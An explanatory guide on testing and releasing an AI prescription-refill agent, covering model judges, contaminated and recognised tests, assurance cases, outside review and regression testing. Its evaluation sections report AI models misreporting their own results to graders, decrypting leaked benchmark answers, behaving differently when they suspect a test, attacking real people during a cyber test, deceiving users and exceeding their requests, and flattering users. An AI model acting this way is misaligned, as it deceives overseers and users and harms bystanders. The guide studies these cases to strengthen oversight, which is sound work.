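The judge's sensitivity still matters, even in tests that allow no failures. Suppose the maker used such a judge to look for misses in the R3 test, and clinicians threw out the false alarms. A judge that catches 90% of misses would let 10% through, so the test would need about 3,330 danger messages instead of 2,995.

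### How well do judges agree with experts?

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of qualifying a judge. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points different reviewers made about a scientific paper were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers then applied the correction to its verdicts on a much larger set. They recalculated the result 10,000 times with slightly different error rates, so that the final figures reflected the uncertainty in the calibration.

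That is good agreement, but 70 similar pairs are only enough to place the sensitivity between about 77% and 93%. The correction also assumes that error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs, including kinds of pairs that may be rare in the calibration set. And a judge's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. For example, the older and smaller model that Rosa and colleagues used to check formal translations often disagreed with them.

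*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) describes systematic errors in model judges, which favoured an answer because of its position in a comparison, because it was longer, or possibly because the judge model had written it itself. A maker can show the judge each pair in both orders and use a judge from a different supplier than the agent's. A narrow question such as "Does the summary mention the fainting?" also leaves less room for a preference for long answers than "Is this a good summary?"

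An agent's explanations can also mislead a reviewer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark for cheating. The automated graders marked some runs as cheating, but after skimming the model's explanations, peralice thought the graders had bugs. A closer look showed that the graders were right and the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Whoever judges a run, whether a person or a model, should therefore have the tool calls and their results as well as the agent's explanation.

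Even the full record may be less informative than it used to be. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. In the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One model, GPT-6 Astra, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A judge that looks for bad intentions in an agent's written reasoning will miss any that the agent doesn't write down.

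The maker should freeze the judge's model version and instructions and record them as it would for any other test equipment. It also has to recheck the judge when the agent changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a calibration for a different model assumes the judge errs at the same rates on both models. A new agent that writes more fluent summaries could break that assumption, because its mistakes may be harder to spot.

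### Test data the model has already seen

An agent's high test score means little if the agent had access to the answers. Models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test.

BrowseComp is a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the benchmark's answers have leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A final-state oracle would have marked those runs as correct.

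The refill agent can't browse the web, and its maker can keep the test messages private. But if the maker rents the model, every test sends those messages to the supplier, so the contract should forbid training on them. The maker can write some new messages for each round of testing. If the agent does clearly worse on the new messages than on old ones of similar difficulty, its model may have been trained on the old ones.

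### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it has not seen the questions before. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

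The 96% figure means that the model almost always considered that it might be in a test, so a tester can no longer assume that a model like this takes the scenario for real. The figure doesn't show that the thought changed the model's behavior. Nor does it show that the model can tell tests from real work, since it might wonder about tests just as often while serving real users. The figure also comes from an alignment evaluation, and a plain request for blood pressure tablets may look much less like a test.

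Figures on the effect of evaluation awareness are scarcer. Anthropic scored transcripts of its automated audits for signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

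peralice added one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a different result. It compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. The correct objective and an incorrect one shifted its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use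 was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. peralice's line also hints at an objective because it mentions agent behaviour, and this may be part of why it had such an effect.

A test can make an agent look safer or less safe than it is in use, and the maker can't assume which. Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence. AISI investigated an incident in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model may behave well only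 because it recognises the test. AISI couldn't rule out this explanation when two other Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research.

This hardly matters for R1 and R2, because the refill agent's monitor blocks a forbidden submission whether or not the model detects the test. It matters more for R3, so the maker should remove obvious clues, such as patients named "Test Patient" or records with three tidy entries, and use real messages in their original form where privacy rules allow. The maker can also compare the miss rate in the test with the miss rate in the trial period, when the agent processes live messages alongside the clinicians. If the mix of messages is the same and the two rates differ by more than chance would explain, the maker should rely on the trial rate.

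## How is the evidence combined to decide on release?

The refill agent's maker now has code that has been reviewed, a count of the danger messages the agent missed, and a report from the people it hired to attack the product. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the agent renew real prescriptions. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it for mistakes.

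### The parts of an assurance case

The argument starts with a claim about the product in a stated use. It divides this claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until evidence such as a test log or a code review can support each one directly. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false. For example, "all the test messages came from one clinic" is a defeater for a claim about a thousand clinics.

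Bloomfield and Rushby developed a strict version called Assurance 2.0. It allows only five kinds of step in an argument, to spare authors the "bewilderment of choice" that comes with free-form arguments.

| Step | What it does | Example from the refill agent |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe enough" becomes "meets R1 to R4 for a stated group of patients" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One sub-claim for each requirement |
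| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one that implies it | "The agent never submits an unlisted medicine" becomes "the submission tool refuses unlisted medicines, and nothing else can reach a pharmacy" |
| Calculation | Works out one figure from others | The joint miss rate of the model and the symptom checklist |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches evidence to a claim | The log of the R3 test |

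If all the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true too. Ensuring this usually requires a side-claim. For example, meeting R1 to R4 makes the agent safe only if those requirements cover every hazard, so the side-claim is that they do.

Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what the maker wants to conclude. For example, "The agent handled 2,995 danger messages without a miss" is a measured claim, while the useful claim is "The agent will miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 at the clinics." The formula for the number of runs supports moving from the first claim to the second only if its assumptions hold, such as independent messages and a fixed configuration, so each assumption becomes a side-claim that needs its own evidence.

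Some evidence adds very little. One of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby use is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the agent misses either 1 danger message in 5,000, which meets R3, or 1 in 500, which doesn't. The better agent would get through 200 messages without a miss 96% of the time, and the worse one 67% of the time. The ratio is only 1.4, so the test barely distinguishes them. With 2,995 messages, the probabilities are 55% and 0.25%, a ratio of about 220. A supplier's statement that its model is "highly reliable" is about as likely either way, so its ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0.

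### A small case for the refill agent

The maker's top claim might be: "Configuration 7 is safe enough to renew prescriptions without a clinician's approval of each one, for adults who write in English about 40 common medicines." Below it are four sub-claims. (A full case would also cover the target for completed requests.)

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A defeater, and the maker's answer |
|---|---|---|
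| R1: no unlisted medicines | Review and tests of the code that compares drug codes | "Another tool can reach a pharmacy." Only the submission tool has the credentials to do so. |
| R2: check before submission | Review and tests of the monitor, and an expert's check of the formula | "A timeout might count as a clear check." The tests include timeouts, and the monitor refused every submission that followed one. |
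| R3: fewer than 1 in 1,000 misses | 2,995 danger messages without a miss | "Engineers tuned the prompt on these messages." The maker fixed configuration 7 before collecting them. |
| R4: no data to outsiders | Credentials that open one record, a list of approved recipients, and a month of attacks by hired testers | "The record system might ignore the limit." Testers tried to open other records with these credentials, and the system refused each time. |

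The argument for R3 depends on probability, while the arguments for the other three depend mostly on what the design makes impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the second kind stronger in general. Their example is the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. An engineer could calculate that a meltdown is very unlikely to arrange the material in the necessary way, but it is more convincing to show that the core doesn't contain enough of that material. The argument for R4 therefore relies mostly on the single-record credential, and the attack tests are mainly used to find mistakes in the design's assumptions.

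### A defeater that succeeds

Suppose a pharmacist who reviews the case adds a defeater: "A medicine on the active list may be one that a hospital has stopped." The maker checks the records of 200 trial-clinic patients who recently came home from hospital. For 14 of them, the list still includes a medicine that the hospital stopped.

All four sub-claims are still true, but the side-claim that they cover every hazard is false. The top claim therefore no longer follows, and the maker can't release configuration 7 as planned. A longer R3 test wouldn't make the side-claim true.

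The maker could give up on release or require a clinician to approve every renewal. Instead, it adds a rule in ordinary code that sends a request to a clinician if a hospital letter has arrived in the past 60 days, unless a clinician has confirmed the medication list since the letter arrived. In the trial data, this rule sends another 4% of requests to clinicians, who judge that they can handle the extra work.

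This raises another defeater, because some hospitals never send a letter. The maker can't refute it for every clinic, so it limits the release to clinics that receive letters electronically from all their local hospitals, and records the occasional lost letter as a residual risk. Clinicians then have to decide whether that risk is tolerable. Under Assurance 2.0, the maker must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk before the case is finished. Refuted defeaters stay in the file, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the maker answered it.

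The decision has changed from "release to any clinic" to "release a modified product to some clinics". The modified product is a new configuration, so the maker also has to establish which of the old evidence still applies.

### How much confidence does a decision need?

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge a case from four perspectives. They ask whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its conclusion is, whether it has survived attempts to refute it, and whether the remaining risks are small enough.

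The maker can make a cautious estimate of its confidence in the top claim by adding up its doubts. Suppose it puts the chance that it is wrong at 1% for R1, 1% for R2, 5% for R3, 2% for R4, and 5% for the claim that the requirements cover every hazard. The chance that at least one of these is wrong is at most the sum, 14%, even if the doubts are related, so the maker can be at least 86% confident in the top claim. Testing R3 at 99% confidence would raise that figure to about 90%. The largest remaining doubt would then be the 5% for missing hazards, which more test messages can't reduce.

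These percentages are judgments. Bloomfield and Rushby call such methods fairly weak and find them useful mainly for deciding where more effort is worthwhile. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) proposes a newer method that uses the way the argument splits each claim.

Whether 86% is enough depends on the decision. In a talk, Bloomfield (2024) reduced the matter to two questions: how confident am I in the claim, and what is the impact on the decision? Bloomfield and Rushby want makers to judge how critical each decision is, as well as how critical the system is. Judging a decision's criticality means asking how much harm a bad decision would do before anyone noticed, and whether the maker could recover from it.

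Mistakenly releasing the refill agent to ten clinics where clinicians still read every message would probably do little harm, because the clinicians would catch most errors the same day and the maker could withdraw the agent. Releasing it to 1,000 clinics without that review requires much more confidence. R4 needs strong evidence even for the small release, because nobody can take back a leaked record.

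Being 95% confident means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. That may be fine for a home fridge, but a regulator that approved twenty autopilots on this basis would expect to be wrong about one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that critical systems need failure rates orders of magnitude lower, and more confidence in those rates. They think the usual AI evaluations, such as random testing and hired attackers, provide "very low confidence", because no established theory connects the results to behaviour in use. This is a fair objection to broad claims about a general-purpose model, but it applies less to R3, where the maker can define the messages and sample them.

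### Three ways AI assurance can go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance can address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques for the right ones, or communicate its claims badly.

They wrote this in 2024 about the safety commitments that AI companies had made in Seoul that year. They thought the commitments focused too narrowly on catastrophes caused by malicious users of very advanced systems and neglected ordinary harms from AI that is only fairly good. These harms can become intolerable when millions of people use the AI. Makers can also overlook risks by defining the system too narrowly. For the refill agent, a case that covered only the software would have missed the outdated medication lists, because the mistake happens at the clinic.

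Bloomfield and Rushby found that the companies' frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model when it failed, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. None of the frameworks they examined mentioned guards or layers of defence outside the model. This criticism is now partly out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has numbered claims, a list of limitations, and sections on sandboxes and on software that blocks actions.

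Its argument still falls short of the strictest standard. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but each of the four sub-claims supporting it uses only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons, but they add up to much less if a single cause, such as a model that hides its aims well, could defeat all four. Assurance 2.0 would require this step to be marked as non-deductive and examined with special care.

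A full case can be too long to communicate well to the people who have to rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "sentencing statement", a short summary of why the system is safe and under what conditions. For example, a clinic manager could act on this statement about the refill agent without reading the test logs: "Code prevents renewals of unlisted medicines. In tests, the agent missed fewer than 1 in 1,000 danger messages from adults writing in English. It should be used only where hospital letters arrive electronically, and should not be relied on for children."

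### Cases written to justify a decision already made

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they can become paperwork, written to argue that a product is safe after the company has already decided to release it. The best-known example of this criticism is the Nimrod Review of 2009, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years, and it should have identified this danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser,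 endorsed the work without having read the reports.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of arguing for safety.

Defenders of Assurance 2.0 largely accept the criticism. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) acknowledges a valid concern about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. It proposes making doubts a formal part of the case. The person writing the case can even start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, in which someone argues the opposite conclusion in full.

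These rules would have made the Nimrod's open hazards hard to ignore, since a finished case can't contain unanswered doubts. But a team under pressure can still satisfy the rules by writing twenty easy defeaters and refuting them all. A reviewer should therefore check whether any defeater changed the design, the intended use or the release date. If none did, the team may not have looked very hard for problems.

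Written cases can also reveal facts that would otherwise stay private. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes being sceptical of such reports until the 186-page August report disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

Another defence is independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. Aviation requires more of it as the possible harm increases. DO-178C requires an independent check for 33 of 71 objectives at level A, 21 of 69 at level B, 8 of 62 at level C and 5 of 26 at level D (Rushby, 2017). For the refill agent, the engineer who wrote the monitor shouldn't be the only person who tests it, and the person who approves the release shouldn't earn a bonus for meeting the launch date. The Nimrod had an independent adviser on paper, so the maker should also check that its reviewers have the time, skill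 and access to do the work.

### Release criteria: GPT-6.1 Astra

A maker can resist pressure to release more easily if, before it sees the results, it writes down what would stop the release. For the refill agent, the criteria could be a single violation of R1 or R2 in any test, more misses than the R3 plan allows, or a single unanswered defeater.

OpenAI applied a criterion of this kind on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people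 had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

The criterion therefore worked as a veto. If OpenAI had averaged all its test scores, the improvement in ability could have offset the poor result on deception. The decision also shows that a company can stop a release a few weeks before launch, which is better evidence that its criteria affect its decisions than any published policy.

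But outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was, or whether it would be the same for the next model. It is easier to hold a maker to R3, because R3 sets a number in advance. Jain also said that development should be safe whether a model stays inside the company or goes to users. A company's own staff may use a model long before its customers do, so internal use needs release criteria too.

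### Outside review: METR and Anthropic

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research (METR, 2026). METR found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests. A reviewer who can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot report that a conclusion is acceptable but the evidence given for it is inadequate, and the next decision might then rely on the same weak survey.

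The August report raised a different problem. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates its research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. The public report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

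METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a true figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was arithmetically defensible, but it understated how close the company was to its own threshold.

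METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

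A threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of about 2 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. With a range that wide, people can reasonably disagree about whether the company has reached a factor of 2. The R3 test avoids this problem by applying its limit to the upper confidence bound. An early-warning threshold could likewise take effect as soon as the company can no longer rule out having crossed it.

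Outside review also depends on who controls the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had 11 weeks, internal data and interviews with about 15 employees, but it didn't try the unreleased models and hadn't asked to. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers still can't check the conclusion for themselves.

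Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also reviewed the August report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but with much less access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In October, the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic asks in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators have expertise in testing advanced models, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

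Access may not be enough if the claims are vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't yet make structured, standardised claims that someone could clearly verify or refute. The refill agent's maker is better placed, because a reviewer can check R1 to R4 one by one. The maker's contract with the reviewer should give the reviewer access to every test record, including those of failed and abandoned tests, and give the maker no veto over the conclusions. It should also let the reviewer disclose whatever the maker has withheld.

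## What must be verified again after a change?

The refill agent's maker planned to release configuration 7, then added the rule about recent hospital letters, creating configuration 8. Nobody has tested configuration 8 on 2,995 danger messages, but the maker only has to test the new rule. The rule is ordinary code outside the model and can only turn renewals into escalations, so every danger message that configuration 7 escalated still reaches a clinician. Replacing the model would require much more testing, even if it meant editing only one line in a settings file.

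### What counts as a change

Configuration control builds on the agent's component inventory. The maker numbers each approved combination of components and settings, and requires a review before anyone changes any part of it.

| Item | Example of a change | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's next model replaces the current one | Every decision the model makes |
| Prompt | An engineer rewords a sentence about tone | Every decision the model makes |
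| Tool | The record tool starts to list discontinued drugs | R1, and every run that reads the list |
| Permission | The agent may now read relatives' records | R4 and the threat model |
| Retrieved data | The clinic rewrites a reference document on side effects | Runs in which the agent reads the document |
| Memory | The agent stores a note that early renewals are fine for travel | Later runs that use the note |
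| Provider settings | The supplier changes a content filter or how long the model reasons by default | Escalations, refusals and delays |

Some of these changes can happen without the maker doing anything, so the log of each run should include the configuration number and a fingerprint of the documents and memory the agent used.

Impact analysis identifies what a change could affect. An engineer follows the traceability links from the changed item to the requirements and tests that depend on it. The engineer asks whether each piece of evidence would still support its claim if the new item behaved differently from the old one. They also look for hazards that the old configuration didn't have.

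### Replacing the refill agent's model

Suppose the supplier offers a newer model and the maker wants to use it.

| Evidence | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review and tests of the R1 and R2 code | Yes | The code checks each submission in the same way, whichever model requests it |
| Results of the R3 test | No | They describe the old model's decisions |
| Clinicians' labels on the R3 messages | Yes | Whether a message reports a danger symptom doesn't depend on the model |
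| Tests of the single-record credential (R4) | Yes | The record system enforces the limit |
| List of approved recipients (R4) | Only if the supplier stays the same | A new supplier would receive patient data |
| Attacks by hired testers | Mostly no | The new model may fall for different attacks |
| Calibration of the model judge | No | The new model's mistakes may be harder to spot |
| Share of requests handled correctly | No | The new model may escalate more or fewer cases |

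Labeling the messages is the most expensive part of the R3 test. The maker can reuse the same 2,995 labeled messages to test the new model if nobody has tuned the new configuration on them, the supplier hasn't trained on them, and they still resemble what patients write. But it can't try one model after another until one passes. A model that violates R3 has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of five such models passes could be as high as 23%.

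A new model often needs a new prompt. The maker should settle the prompt using messages that aren't in the R3 test, then run the test on the new model with the final prompt. Clinicians should also read a sample of complete runs, since the new model might do something that R1 to R4 don't cover, such as answering a patient's side question with medical advice.

### Testing whether the new version is worse

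For results that vary between runs, *AgentAssay* defines a regression as a drop in the success rate of more than a chosen margin. Its tests return pass, fail or inconclusive, which means there were too few runs to decide.

An ordinary significance test can miss a real drop in performance after a change. Suppose the old version handles 97 of 100 requests correctly and the new one handles 92. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the five-point drop could easily be real. A maker who treats "no significant difference" as a pass can make any new version pass by running a small enough test.

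A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the maker has to collect enough evidence to reject this. Suppose clinicians judge that configuration 8 handles 97% of requests correctly, with most of the errors being needless escalations, and the maker can tolerate a drop of one percentage point. If the two versions are in fact equally good, the number of runs needed for each is

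n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

- p is the success rate, 0.97.
- d is the tolerated drop, 0.01.
- z₁ is 1.645, for a 5% chance of accepting a version that is a full point worse.
- z₂ is 0.842, for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of accepting a version that is equally good.

This gives 6.18 × 0.0582 / 0.0001, or about 3,600 runs per version. The new version then passes if it has at most about 12 more failures than the old version. An equally good version still fails this test one time in five, and lowering that to one in ten takes about 5,000 runs per version. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. If the new version's true success rate is 98%, about 750 runs per version are enough.

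The one-point margin is acceptable for needless escalations but far too loose for R3, because an agent could go from missing 1 danger message in 1,000 to missing 11 and still be within it. R3 therefore keeps its own fixed limit.

Small losses can also add up. If five updates each lose just under one percentage point, the agent ends up at about 92%, even though every update passed. To prevent this, the maker can compare each new version with both the first release and the previous one.

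### Running both versions on the same tasks

Some requests are harder than others, and if each version gets different requests, one may do worse only because its set was harder. Giving both versions the same requests removes this source of error. Only the requests on which exactly one version succeeds then affect the comparison, and the formula becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (share of requests on which the versions disagree) / d²

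| Versions disagree on | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 5.8% (their failures are unrelated) | about 3,600 |
| 3% | about 1,850 |
| 2% | about 1,240 |
| 1% | about 620 |

Non-determinism limits the saving from pairing. If every request has the same 3% chance of failing at random, the pass/fail results of two runs of the same version will differ on 5.8% of requests, and pairing gains nothing. Pairing helps when the same few requests cause most of the failures.

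*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired test of a real medical product, Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose a lung disease. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for the maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, and the versions agreed on 96.7% of them. Among patients without the disease, the share correctly cleared rose by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +3.7. Testing each version on a separate group of the same size would have made the interval about three times as wide. The new version passed easily, but the test allowed a drop of up to 10 points, which is far too loose for the refill agent.

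The maker can also stop a test early if it fixes the stopping rule in advance. In a sequential test, a program updates a ratio after each run. The ratio is the probability of the results so far if the new version succeeds 97% of the time, divided by their probability if it succeeds 96% of the time. Each success multiplies the ratio by 1.01 and each failure by 0.75. The maker accepts the new version if the ratio reaches 16 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 0.21. If the old version's 97% success rate is already well established, an equally good new version needs about 1,300 runs on average. *AgentAssay* reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in its experiments.

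The paper estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 7,200 runs would cost $36,000 to $108,000. But its own 7,605 test runs cost $227 in total. At that lower price, the refill agent's maker would spend far more on clinicians' time than on computing.

*AgentAssay* also compares "behavioural fingerprints", short numerical summaries of features such as which tools an agent used. In its experiments, these comparisons detected 86% of regressions, while pass/fail results detected none. A fingerprint can also change because the agent has improved, so someone still has to look at the runs.

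### What an average can hide

Suppose relatives write 2% of the messages, and the new model's success rate on those messages falls from 97% to 72%. The overall rate drops by only half a point, which is within the margin. *CASPER* (2026) looks for regressions in "slices", groups of related cases on which a model should perform about equally well, because single cases are too noisy to judge by and an overall average is too coarse. For the refill agent, slices could be medicines, kinds of symptom, or who is writing. With 40 slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the maker should expect about two false alarms per test, so an alarm is a reason to run more cases from that slice before rejecting the version.

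*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite, a small fixed set of cases that covers the main tasks and all previously observed failures. It runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or a large part of the documents changes. The suite is good at catching old faults that return, but it is less useful for estimating a success rate because engineers will have spent months fixing those same cases.

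### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change can pass every test and still be bad. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The company's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch because of the positive user reactions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

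The users' approval was weak evidence against sycophancy, since people often like being agreed with. That preference may also have helped cause the sycophancy, because the update combined several changes, one of which trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

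The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgment. It planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. It had expected this update to be minor and hadn't announced it, so it promised to announce even subtle updates in the future.

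A more agreeable model could be dangerous in the refill agent, because a patient who writes "I'm sure the dizziness is nothing, please just renew it" might get her way. A regression suite without insistent patients would miss this, so the maker should add test cases with such patients before it changes models. The maker should also prepare an emergency response that needs no new testing. OpenAI had to edit a prompt on a Sunday night, but the refill agent's maker can have ordinary code send every request to clinicians until the old version is running again.

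### Changes the maker doesn't start

Under US device rules, a design change triggers new verification. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that generative AI may change continuously, or its performance may drift, without a separate design change to trigger verification. If a maker rents its model, the supplier may also change the model without telling customers or withdraw a version.

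The first protection is a pinned version, a dated release of the model that the supplier promises not to change. The supplier may still change its filters or server software, and pinning ends when the supplier retires the version. A maker that runs a downloadable model on its own servers avoids both problems but has to operate and secure the model itself.

The second is a notice clause in the contract. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, advises makers to negotiate pinning and notice with their suppliers now. The notice period has to be long enough to repeat the tests. If the maker needs fresh danger messages for R3, ten clinics take about nine months to supply them, so six months' notice would be too short unless the maker keeps a reserve of labelled messages that no engineer has seen. The clause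 should also keep the old and new versions available together for a while, so that the maker can run both on the same requests and go back to the old one if the new one fails in use.

Scheduled re-testing can reveal unannounced changes. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unexpected change by a cloud supplier. Whether it is enough depends on the size of the change. Suppose the refill agent is tested on the same 200 requests every night and normally fails about 6. If its success rate fell to 71%, it would fail about 58, and the maker would know by morning. If the rate fell to 96%, it would fail about 8, which could easily be chance. Over 30 nights, the total would clearly differ, at about 240 failures instead of 180, but patients would already have been using the worse version for a month.

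### Authorising changes in advance

A maker of medical devices normally needs the FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission for specific changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA finalised its advice for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current edition is the FDA's version of August 2025, which keeps the same three parts:

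- The description of modifications lists each planned change and states whether a person or the software itself will make it.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, any retraining, the tests with their pass criteria, and how the maker will release the update and inform users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

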